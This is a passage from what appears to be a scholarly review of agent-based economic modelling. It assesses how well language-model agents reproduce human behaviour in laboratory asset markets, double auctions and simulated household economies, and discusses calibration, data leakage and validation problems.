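Convergence under one learning algorithm coincided with convergence under another only about 60 per cent of the time on average, which is evidence against Farmer's view that these algorithms tend to behave alike.

Random games may be a poor guide to real markets, as Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge, because people design markets and may avoid rules that produce endless cycles. Convergence also depends on the order of play. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that when players take turns in a fixed order, best replies almost never lead to an equilibrium in large games. When the order is random, best replies lead to one in almost all large games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Firms that change their prices at irregular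 times may therefore reach an equilibrium more often than firms that take strict turns.

Learning that never settles can still be realistic, and Farmer expects such instability in real economies, but it makes his comparison harder to carry out. A modeller would have to train many populations under each policy and check that results differed more between policies than between runs under the same policy. Brusatin and colleagues freeze the agents' rules after training, which gives a stable economy to measure but hides any change in behaviour that further learning would have caused.

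### The missing comparison with people

None of these studies compares retrained agents with people's response to a real policy change. The 2020 tax experiment comes closest, because the same people played under four tax systems. But the researchers compared the overall results of each tax and did not test whether individual players changed their work in the same way as the simulated workers. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed many kinds of simulated economy, including newer ones in which language models pursue the goals, and found that few were continually checked against real observations.

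Data for such a test already exist. In the laboratory economy of Assenza and colleagues, people's forecasts made inflation explode under a weak interest-rate rule and settle under a stronger one. A modeller could fit $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the forecasts made under the weak rule, retrain the agents under the stronger one, and check whether inflation settles as it did with people. The Bank of England's 2014 limit on large mortgages would be a harder test, because lenders and house prices were changing at the same time.

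## Language models in place of human traders in laboratory markets

Economists can also use the laboratory markets in which they measured people's forecasting rules to test language-model agents, a newer kind of simulated participant whose decisions come from a large language model. The researcher prompts the model with the instructions that human subjects received, lets several copies interact in one market, and compares their prices and individual decisions with those from the human experiment. Nobody writes the behavioural rule or trains the agent on records of that market. The rule is whatever the model does in response to its prompt, and the researcher chooses only the model, the wording of the prompt and a few technical settings.

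### How a model takes part

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiment that compared positive and negative feedback. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in March and April 2024. Six copies of one model took the places of the six people in each market. A round went as follows:

1. The program sent each copy the original instructions, with a note on how to format the answer.
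2. It added all past prices, the copy's own past forecasts and its earnings.
3. Each copy wrote out its reasoning and then a forecast.
4. The program calculated the price and each copy's earnings as in the original experiment.

A language model writes by drawing each piece of text at random from a list of candidates with probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering 62 and a 20 per cent chance of answering 65. At a temperature of 0.3, it would answer 62 about 99 per cent of the time. Since all six copies are the same model, a high temperature is one of the few things that make them differ.

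The memory of each copy of the language model is the number of its own earlier answers it can access. Every copy receives the full list of prices at every memory setting, so memory mainly determines whether it also receives the reasoning behind its recent forecasts.

### Trend-following with less variety

Like people, the GPT agents followed price trends under positive feedback and ignored them under negative feedback. GPT-4's weights on the last price change were close to the human averages of 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. GPT-3.5's weights were also near zero under negative feedback but above the human average under positive feedback.

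The prices were less similar to those in the human markets. Under negative feedback, prices settled near 60 after 10 to 15 rounds with GPT-4 and about 25 with GPT-3.5; most human groups took 10 or fewer. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced long, slow price swings that never settled, while GPT-4's prices quickly settled slightly above 60, as one human group's had.

These results depend on the models' memory and temperature settings. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried memories of one, three and five rounds with temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. With a memory of one round, GPT-4 did not converge in either market, and under negative feedback its forecasts stayed so far from the price that the researchers could not estimate its rule. Temperature mattered less. For their main comparison, they chose a memory of three rounds and a temperature of 1 because this combination seemed to match people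 best. The comparison is therefore partly a calibration, and validating the settings would require a new market.

The copies also differed from one another much less than people do. Under positive feedback, no group of GPT agents started from the last price and added the trend, as one cluster of people did. The paper describes the agents' behaviour under negative feedback inconsistently, as repeating the last price in one passage and as "less naive and more obstinate" than people in another. As with people, prices that have settled may not contain enough information to tell the two rules apart.

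One GPT-3.5 bubble burst after an agent wrote in round 39 that it expected the price to rise further but gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. The rise stopped, and the other agents gradually followed the price down. The high sampling temperature had probably produced the low number by chance. A model's written reasons are therefore not always a reliable account of its decision.

### The 1988 bubble experiments

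Participants in these markets only forecast. In 1988 Vernon Smith and two colleagues published experiments in which people traded an asset. Bubbles and crashes formed even though everyone had full information about what the asset would pay. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of this design in which the asset's value stays constant. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each round, cash earns 5 per cent and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.7. After 30 rounds the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share that will be worth 14 next round is worth $(14+0.7)/1.05=14$ now, so its value is 14 throughout.

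The experiment included three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and 19 markets with a total of 342 people. The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. They could also write notes on their plans and insights, which the program gave back to them in the next round.

Prices in the human markets averaged 31 and reached 102, although the asset's fundamental value was 14. Prices stayed close to 14 in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, and Mistral Large produced a smaller bubble that ended with the price below 14. In GPT-3.5's markets the price rose slowly and never crashed. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's markets it fell well below 14 and later recovered. When four copies of each model traded together, two of three markets stayed near 14 and the third had a smaller bubble than the human markets. Henning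 and colleagues advise against using such models to replace human subjects or to pilot human experiments.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, reach a more favourable conclusion from almost the same market, shortened to 20 rounds and run with 14 models. The average price across all models rose above 14 and then fell back. When buyers wanted more shares than sellers offered, the price tended to rise in the next round, as it had in the 1988 experiments. The agents also extrapolated from recent price changes, so a 10 per cent price rise in the latest round increased the return they expected over the next ten rounds by about four percentage points.

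The two conclusions are compatible, because the second study has no human markets of its own and mostly compares shapes and correlations with published findings. The table instead compares the size of the errors, measured as the typical distance of the price from 14. This is the square root of the mean squared error that each study reports.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
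| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | – |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | – |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | less than 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| People (average of 19 markets) | 20.7 | – |

Even the most bubble-prone models deviated from 14 only about half as much as people did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are in both studies, had errors six times as large in the second study as in the first. The difference in wording does not obviously explain the gap, because the second study's prompt stated that a share was always worth exactly 14, which should have made bubbles less likely. The studies also differ in the number of rounds and in how much of the price history the agents saw, and neither study tested which difference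 mattered.

Ouyang and Sui also report a disposition effect, the human tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. An agent was about three percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the price was above the average it had paid, even after allowing for its forecasts. This evidence is weak because the calculation treats the four initial shares as bought for 14. A "gain" therefore often means only that the price is above the share's true value, in which case selling is the right decision.

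### Prompts that enlarge or shrink a bubble

Ouyang and Sui then changed the prompts. For each of 20 psychological mechanisms, such as chasing trends or believing that "this time is different", they wrote one instruction to encourage it and another to discourage it. They gave every trader in the market the same instruction. Without any extra instruction, the reported figure, which appears to be an average price, was 17.0. Encouraging trend-chasing raised it to 22.3, and encouraging the belief in a new era raised it to 22.5. Discouraging extrapolation lowered it to 14.7. Most of the 20 encouraging prompts had no clear effect, and encouraging loss aversion lowered the figure to 14.1.

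They see this as a possible tool for regulators, who could require stabilising instructions in the prompts of trading programs. It is a problem for economists who want to simulate people, because the extra instructions moved the price across much of the range that separates one model from another, and the method provides no way to determine which instructions describe a human trader. The objection that rules are ad hoc therefore applies to the prompt. The prompt in this study already described the agents as "rational" and profit-maximising, but the human subjects in Henning and colleagues' experiment were not told this about themselves.

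### Fifteen models in the 2008 market

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in the forecasting market from 2008, where human groups had produced very large bubbles around a fundamental value of 60. They used a memory of two rounds and a temperature of 1. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. The table shows nine of the models, with average peak prices calculated from the reported overpricing.

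| Traders | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 95 | – | – |
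| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Five models produced bubbles. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast a price of 60 or very close to it throughout, as rational expectations predicts. The remaining seven produced no bubbles but were not rational either, because at least 79 per cent of their agents made systematically biased forecasts, compared with 69 per cent of people.

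Saxena and colleagues consider Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the closest to people overall. It matches people better than any version of rational expectations in how far prices rise, how much they vary and how biased the forecasts are. But bubbles in its markets grew more than twice as fast as in people's markets and took more than twice as long to deflate.

Bubbles formed only when the model had middling ability and also extrapolated boldly. The researchers measured ability with three tests of mathematics and science. To measure boldness, they showed every model the same gently accelerating prices and asked for the next one. Weaker models mostly extended trends in a straight line, which is too slow to keep a bubble growing against the pull of the fundamental value. The strongest models correctly calculated that the asset was worth 60.

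More reasoning did not always make a model more rational. Qwen3-14B has a switch that turns off the reasoning it writes before answering. It formed bubbles in all 20 runs with the reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When told to look for accelerating trends, it formed bubbles in 52 per cent of runs even without the reasoning. Memory and temperature mattered much less. Across nine combinations of the two settings, it formed bubbles in 56 of 58 runs.

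Markets made up of a single model were nearly always predictable, but markets that combined different models were not. Saxena and colleagues put six models in one market, two that formed bubbles in single-model markets and four that did not. Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs. Some came early, others came after 25 calm rounds, and some markets had several. Outcomes still varied at a temperature of 0.3, so most of the variation probably came from the combination of models rather than from randomness in their responses.

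The two models that had forecast 60 on their own changed their behaviour in the mixed market. Had they kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650, but it went much higher. To study this, the researchers placed one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend, much as people do in the heuristic switching model. GPT-5 Mini shifted gradually and earned 320 points a round out of a possible 1,300. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned 536. Bubbles rose and burst faster with Gemini-3-Flash in the market and more slowly with GPT-5 Mini.

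Forecasting 60 is rational only if everyone else does too. Economists who test a model only against copies of itself could therefore mistake an adaptive trader for one with a fixed belief in fundamental value.

### Smith's double auction

Human markets sometimes behave as theory predicts. In 1962 Vernon Smith showed that ordinary people can quickly find the equilibrium price without anyone telling them what it is. In his double auction, each buyer knows the most they can pay and each seller knows the least they can accept. Anyone can announce a price, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer.

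*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats this with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The market has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, whose price limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so the equilibrium is six trades at that price. Each of the five rounds has up to 300 turns. On each turn, the program picks an agent at random, which may improve on the best bid or offer, or accept the other side's price.

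The main measure is price dispersion, the typical distance of trade prices from $2.00 as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. The model figures are averages over ten runs.

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 | – |
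| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 0.72 |

In the last round, people's prices were typically 7 cents from equilibrium, while GPT-5.4 mini's were 23 cents away. After five rounds, the best model was only as close to equilibrium as people had been at the start. Dispersion fell steadily for people and mostly fell for GPT-5.4 mini, but it went up and down for the two larger models.

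The individual offers explain much of this. Most agents improved the best price by one cent at a time, which protects the profit on a trade but risks making no trade. A one-dollar gap between the best bid and the best ask takes 100 such steps to close. GPT-5.4 nearly always waited until the gap had almost disappeared, so rounds often ended before all the profitable trades had been made. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted prices across gaps of about 50 cents, which brought more trades but at widely scattered prices. Longer rounds might have let GPT-5.4 complete more trades, but human traders did not need the extra time.

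Smith's figures come from a single session, so the exact size of the human lead is uncertain. But decades of later experiments have confirmed that people converge in such auctions, and the difference from the two larger models is too large for one unusual group to explain. In an earlier study, Jia and Yuan (2024) used other models and simpler trading rules and also found no convergence.

### Why the findings differ

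Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a bubble. Ouyang and Sui count any price above 14 as a bubble, whereas Saxena and colleagues require a price five times the fundamental value. The average human price in Henning and colleagues' markets was only a little over twice the fundamental value, so it would not count as a bubble under the stricter definition.

The market design also matters, so a model can do well in one market and badly in another. In the 2008 forecasting market, the price follows directly from the average forecast, so six agents who follow the same trend can push it to almost any height. In a trading market, a few agents who know that a share is worth 14 can hold the price down by selling until they run out of shares. Smith's auction tests whether agents will give up a little profit to complete a trade.

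Differences between models are at least as large. Llama 3.1 70B deviated from the fundamental value by 10.7, while Llama 3.3 70B, from the same family, deviated by only 0.2. Memory determined whether GPT-4 converged in 2024 but made little difference to the three models that Saxena and colleagues checked, perhaps because all three already behaved consistently without it.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, note that there are no established guidelines for designing economic experiments on language models, and propose eight practical tactics. Until researchers adopt shared guidelines like these, results are hard to compare across studies, and a finding is best read as applying only to the model, prompt and market tested.

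### Have the models read the experiments?

Economists published the human results years before these models existed, so the results may be in the models' training data. Such data leakage could distort the comparison, because a model might reproduce the bubbles described in that data, or recognise the exercise and give the textbook answer.

To test for leakage, Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' written reasons for words that might reveal it. They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from. GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini-3-Flash identified the paper and its authors. These four and Gemini-2.5-Flash also described its main result in at least some attempts. None of the five reported that prices had approached 1,000, and most guessed between 100 and 300. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes used the price equation, which its instructions did not contain.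 The other models, including Qwen3-14B, showed no signs of leakage.

The researchers conclude that leakage does not drive their main results, because no model copied the human prices. This argument is convincing for the bubbles of Qwen3-14B, but less so for the three models that forecast 60, which are all among the five with signs of leakage. They are also among the most capable, so we cannot tell from the data whether they worked out the value or recognised the problem. The same doubt applies to o3, whose bubbles resemble people's in height and in how fast they burst.

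Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that their models probably learned about behavioural biases, and even about the 1988 experiments, from their training data. They argue that the biases are still more than mimicry, partly because prompts can strengthen or weaken them. This is inconclusive, because a model that only imitated descriptions of trend-chasing would also respond to an instruction to chase trends. Their stronger point is that market-wide patterns, such as the link between excess demand and the next price, arise from many agents trading with one another.

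Leakage from the training data cannot explain the double auction results, because the models failed to reach the price that any account of Smith's work would have led them to expect. Henning and colleagues' comparison is also less exposed to leakage than most, because they ran their own human markets instead of using published prices, although the experimental design is old. The safest test would compare a model with people in a new experiment run after the model's training data ended.

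### Are newer models closer to people?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are more human-like. In the bubble markets, the most capable models tended to be less like people because they stayed closer to fundamental value. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash did this in the 2008 market, and in Ouyang and Sui's markets the newer Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were far steadier than Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet strayed slightly further from fundamental value than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The oldest model in these studies, GPT-3.5, was not especially human-like either, since its bubbles in the trading market never crashed.

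In the double auction, people trade close to the textbook result, and the two larger models were further from both people and that result than the small model was. Struski and colleagues did not design their study to test the effect of size, and three models are too few to establish it. Their results do, however, rule out the idea that models become more rational in every market as they improve. These results may not hold for later models, since a single update removed the bubbles from Llama's markets.

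An economist who wants to simulate human traders could instead look for the model that behaves most like them, as Qwen3-14B does in the 2008 market. Choosing it from 15 candidates because it fits the human data is a form of calibration, with the choice of model as the parameter. A validation test would then run the same model, with the same settings, in a market that was not used to choose it, such as the double auction or the 2009 market with negative feedback.

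## Language models as households and investors in simulated economies

In the laboratory markets, economists could compare a language model's forecasts with those of people who had read the same instructions. No comparable human record exists for a model that plays a household through twenty years of wages, prices and taxes, so most researchers who build such economies began by checking them against broad regularities in national statistics.

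### EconAgent's households

In *EconAgent*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to make every decision for 100 simulated American households over 240 months. Each month, the program sends the model a paragraph describing one household. One example describes Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York, and gives his expected pay ($84,145), his spending and tax last month, the tax brackets, the price of goods, his savings ($12,456) and the interest rate. The model returns two numbers between 0 and 1, one for his willingness to work and one for the share of his savings and income that he will spend on essential goods. Once a quarter, the model also writes a reflection on recent economic conditions, which the program includes in later prompts.

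Ordinary equations do the rest. If the model answers 0.9 for work, the household works with a probability of 90 per cent. Each worker produces 168 units a month, one for each hour. The program then compares the demand for goods $D$ with the stock $G$:

$$\varphi=\frac{D-G}{\max(D,G)}$$

Wages and the price rise when $\varphi$ is positive and fall when it is negative. The percentage change is random, with a maximum of 5 per cent times the size of $\varphi$ for wages and 10 per cent times the size of $\varphi$ for the price. If households want 14,000 units and 20,000 are in stock, $\varphi$ is −0.3, so wages fall by up to 1.5 per cent and the price by up to 3 per cent.

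The model has no firms and nobody loses a job, so unemployment is the share of households that chose not to work. The prompt still tells these households that they "became unemployed" and offers them a job. Li, Gao and colleagues expected this wording to make them more willing to work the next month. Part of the behavioural rule is therefore written in the prompt rather than as an equation.

After the third year, inflation stayed between −5 and 5 per cent, and unemployment was mostly between 2 and 12 per cent. The team then tested the Phillips curve, the tendency of wages to rise more slowly when unemployment is high, and Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. The simulated correlations were −0.619 for the Phillips curve and −0.918 for Okun's law, both with the expected sign. Decision rules from two older agent-based models gave a Phillips curve that sloped the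 wrong way, but the team had taken those rules out of the larger models they were designed for.

### Two regularities, one of them automatic

Later papers differ on whether EconAgent passes both tests. *SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as passing both, as the original paper reports. *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EconAgent and the other models it compared each fail at least one, without saying which one EconAgent failed. Both accounts may be right, because the *EconAI* experiments used GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-3.5.

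It matters more whether passing means anything. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt EconAgent's economy and found that Okun's law holds in it almost by definition. With $N$ households and an unemployment rate of $u$, monthly output is

$$Y=168\,N(1-u)$$

In the simulation, output is proportional to the number of households working, so a rise in unemployment from 5 to 6 per cent cuts output by about 1.05 per cent, however households make their decisions. When Itkin had every household decide whether to work by tossing a coin, the Okun's law correlation was −0.998, stronger than with GPT-3.5. Real firms can keep idle staff or ask for overtime, so in a real economy Okun's law is a finding about behaviour.

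The Phillips curve is a better test. When fewer people work, they produce fewer goods, and the shortage tends to push wages up, which is the opposite of the Phillips curve. Reversing this requires particular household behaviour, and Li, Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to households spending less when unemployment is high. Itkin tried several rules and found that these spending cuts could not push the correlation below about −0.43. A rule under which households work more when prices are rising reached −0.80, so the original explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

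Itkin also collected several thousand decisions from a DeepSeek model in the role of EconAgent's households, fitted a 12-parameter formula to them, and used the formula to generate the decisions in the simulated economy. Itkin varied whether the prompt asked the model to reason before answering and whether it described inflation in plain or dramatic words. The table gives the resulting Phillips correlations.

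| Prompt | Plain wording | Dramatic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Reason first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

With decisions from one version of the prompt, the correlation also varied with the number of households, from −0.34 with 20 to −0.61 with 500. *Shachi* (2025) describes a rerun of EconAgent in which the economy's behaviour differed between language models. A value near −0.619 is therefore a weak target. Li, Gao and colleagues did not take it from any country's data either, since they tested only whether the sign was right.

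### Richer economies, similar tests

Liu, Cao and colleagues gave their EconAI households a longer memory and a sentiment index. The index keeps between 80 and 95 per cent of its previous value each time the language model updates it. If it stands at 0.2, the model's new reading is −0.6 and 90 per cent carries over, the index falls only to 0.12. The Phillips correlation was −0.522, which they attribute to cautious households, and they say they did not hard-code the slope. But their equations make households with negative sentiment spend less and work more, so a hand-written rule produces much of the caution.

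Feng and colleagues added firms, a government and a central bank in SimCity, and drew up a longer checklist of regularities. It includes Engel's law, the tendency of richer households to spend a smaller share of their income on food. SimCity requires every household to spend a minimum amount on certain essential goods. If the minimum is $400, it takes 40 per cent of an income of $1,000 but 10 per cent of an income of $4,000, so Engel's law would tend to hold even if households spent the rest at random. To screen for this problem, Itkin proposes running the economy with agents that make no real decisions and discarding any regularity that still appears.

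EconAgent and EconAI also simulated the pandemic by adding one sentence about the US national emergency to the prompts from March 2020 onward. Adding such an event to a rule-based model would take much more work. Unemployment jumped in both simulations, but their language models had been trained on text written after March 2020, so data leakage may explain the jump.

### Measuring a language model's biases

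Another approach is to calibrate the agents before they enter an economy. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave four language models invented financial problems and estimated eight biases from their answers. One is extrapolation, $\theta$, in the forecast

$$\hat r_{t+1}=\bar r+\theta\,(r_t-\bar r)$$

where $r_t$ is the latest return and $\bar r$ the average. If the average is 1 per cent and the latest return was 5 per cent, someone with a $\theta$ of 0.60 forecasts 3.4 per cent. Yee and Koh measured each bias under a prompt that described a rational investor and again under prompts that described biased ones, such as an investor who believes that trends persist.

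| Bias | Rational prompt | Biased prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Loss aversion | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Following the crowd | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Anchoring on an arbitrary number | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 |

Yee and Koh count the first four as strong successes, meaning they came within 20 per cent of the human figure. The biased prompts overshot it by 29 to 56 per cent. For three of the four, the human value lies between the results of the two prompts, so a milder description might reproduce it. But a modeller who already knows that people's extrapolation is about 0.60 can put that number straight into a simulation. The language model is useful only where no human measurement exists, and in those cases nobody can tell which prompt is right.

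They also put the numbers into a small market with equal groups of rational and extrapolating traders. The language model itself took no part. They report momentum, the correlation between returns up to six months apart, of 0.12 with the human value and 0.18 with 0.88, against 0.14 in American share prices. The published equations do not seem to give this result. They imply that, apart from a constant factor, the price is

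$$p_t=v_t+k\,(v_t-v_{t-1}),\qquad k=\theta/2$$

where $v_t$ is the fundamental value, which changes by an unpredictable amount $\epsilon_t$ each month. The price change is then $(1+k)\epsilon_t-k\epsilon_{t-1}$. Good news lifts the price too far, and the excess disappears a month later. With a $\theta$ of 0.88, the correlation between one month's change and the next is −0.28, and it is zero at longer gaps. Either the simulation contains something the description leaves out or the reported figures are wrong. Until someone settles this, the match with real momentum is no evidence for either value of $\theta$.

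### Investors who change their style

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested a more complicated behaviour: switching between fundamental and technical trading, which Franke and Westerhoff modelled with equations. They gave 32 agents the real 2024 prices of five American shares, and every ten trading days each agent decided whether to keep its trading style. Prompts assigned each of four traits to half the agents, so that every combination was represented: reluctance to switch after a loss, a tendency to follow the majority, sensitivity to the other style's profits, and sensitivity to mispriced shares.

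The team then checked whether agents with a trait acted on it more than agents without it. Loss aversion had the predicted effect in all four language models. Sensitivity to mispricing had no significant effect in any. Herding had the predicted effect only in Qwen, and sensitivity to profits only in GPT-4o mini, each with a $p$-value of 0.04. These two results are weak evidence, because 12 tests on the three traits other than loss aversion would produce 0.6 results significant at the 5% level by chance, on average.

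The study compared the agents with financial theory rather than with records of real investors, so it tests whether a prompt produces the behaviour that theory links to a trait. Real investors may not follow the theory. The failure on mispricing may have occurred because the information listed for the switching decision includes profits and the popularity of each style but no estimate of what the shares are worth. The agents also traded at historical prices, so their switching could not move the market, and that effect is the reason economists model switching.

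### Harder to validate, or easier to experiment on?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations of this kind, mostly of social life rather than economies. They found that many researchers judged a simulation by whether the agents seemed believable, and that even the most careful validation fell short. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make validation harder, even though agents that talk like people are in some ways more realistic. As with Centaur, nobody can read the rule an agent follows, so it is difficult to trace which part of its behaviour caused an aggregate pattern.

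Using language models as agents removes a check against missing mechanisms. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who wrote in 1963 that a simulation forces theorists to be complete, because the program will not run if they leave out a necessary mechanism. A language model still runs and fills the gap with something plausible. In EconAgent, every household reacts to falling prices, although the prompt contains no theory of how it should.

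One reply is to question the language model and then replace it with a readable rule, as Itkin did with the 12-parameter formula. According to Itkin's analysis, this works well when all agents respond to the same economy-wide figures, because the formula's error then shrinks with the square root of the number of agents. Quadrupling the number of households, for example, halves the error. When agents respond to their neighbours or to a community, as in Schelling's city, part of the error remains however many agents there are.

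Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, keep the language model and experiment on it. Their method, RePair, has four steps:

1. The researchers adjust the simulated world without any candidate rule until the agents can take the relevant actions and the outcome has room to move both ways.
2. They write each candidate rule as one sentence and record in advance which way it should push the outcome.
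3. They run the world with and without the sentence, keeping everything else the same, and repeat this with different language models and different wordings.
4. They read the logs to see whether the agents did what the rule describes, and whether they did it before the outcome changed.

A version of Schelling's problem measured how much faster white households left a neighbourhood than Black households. A dislike of being in the minority widened this gap most consistently, and a preference for integration narrowed it most clearly. Across four simulated worlds, 12 of 23 rules had an effect whose 90 per cent interval lay entirely on the predicted side of zero. If none of the rules had any effect, only about one would have passed this test.

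In a game about contributing to a common fund, describing agents' dislike of inequality in different words moved contributions in opposite directions, although the researchers had checked that the wordings meant the same thing. Moving a sentence to another place in an agent's description could also change its effect. In a simulation designed to study how cooperation spreads, some rules raised contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what others did, so contagion could not have caused that increase. Comparing only the totals would not have revealed this.

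RePair partly addresses the complaint that nobody can trace causes in these simulations, but not the complaint about validation, because all its evidence comes from inside the simulated world. Liu, Shang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the method to screen explanations before testing them on people.

### Copies of real people

A more direct test compares agents with the individuals they represent. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model each transcript. The model then answered a long social survey as that person and matched about 69 per cent of the person's answers. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the agents were about 85 per cent as accurate as the participants.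 On that same relative scale, agents given only a person's demographic details scored about 71 per cent.

A later test was less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, built "digital twins" from people's answers to a long questionnaire and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, no better than agents given only demographic details. The correlation between a twin's answers and its person's was only about 0.2, although using the questionnaire answers improved it.

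Both figures can be true at once. If most people answer 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, a twin that always answers 4 is rarely far wrong, but its answers don't show how people differ. An economic simulation needs those differences. The effect of a rise in interest rates on spending, for example, depends on which households cut back and how much debt they have, and a simulation of a thousand near-identical households would not capture this even if their average were right.

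### Economic world models

In 2026 several teams proposed a more ambitious programme under the name "economic world models". Han and colleagues define such a model as a system that predicts how an economy moves by modelling how the agents in it observe, reason and act. They sort existing work into six ascending levels: agents with fixed rules, learning agents, language-model agents, agents that evolve, institutions that evolve, and a "twin" kept in line with real observations. They warn that a system at a high level may still give inconsistent answers to what-if questions.

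*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) simulates households with neural networks trained on American spending surveys from 2014 to 2018, and uses language models only as tax planners. On surveys from 2020 to 2024, the distribution of predicted household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9 per cent. This overstates how well the networks predict, because each prediction starts from what the household was actually spending at an earlier interview and adds a predicted change. The typical error in the predicted changes was 88 per cent of the natural spread for spending and 94 per cent for hours worked, so the networks explained only roughly 22 and 11 per cent of the variation. About 24 per cent of people in the survey worked no hours, but only 7 per cent of the predictions were zero.

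The team then simulated the whole economy forward from 2014, with its other parameters calibrated on 2015 to 2019. Over the next five years, the simulation's error for the level of output was 2.45 per cent, against 3.69 per cent for an equilibrium model by Mark Gertler. For yearly output growth, the two models' errors were about equal, at 2.71 and 2.66 percentage points, and neither model predicted the contraction of 2020. Mi and colleagues did not report a comparison with an AR(1), the simple statistical forecast that the Austrian model failed to beat.

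In the last experiment, a language model chose tax policies. When it could first try out candidates in the simulated economy, simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher than when it chose directly, and 10.29 per cent higher when the scenario included an epidemic. The same simulator was used for both practice and scoring, as with the trading program trained in MarS. A tax policy that raised a real economy's GDP by a tenth within a year would be extraordinary, so the size of the gain is a reason to suspect that the chosen policies exploited a weakness in the simulator.
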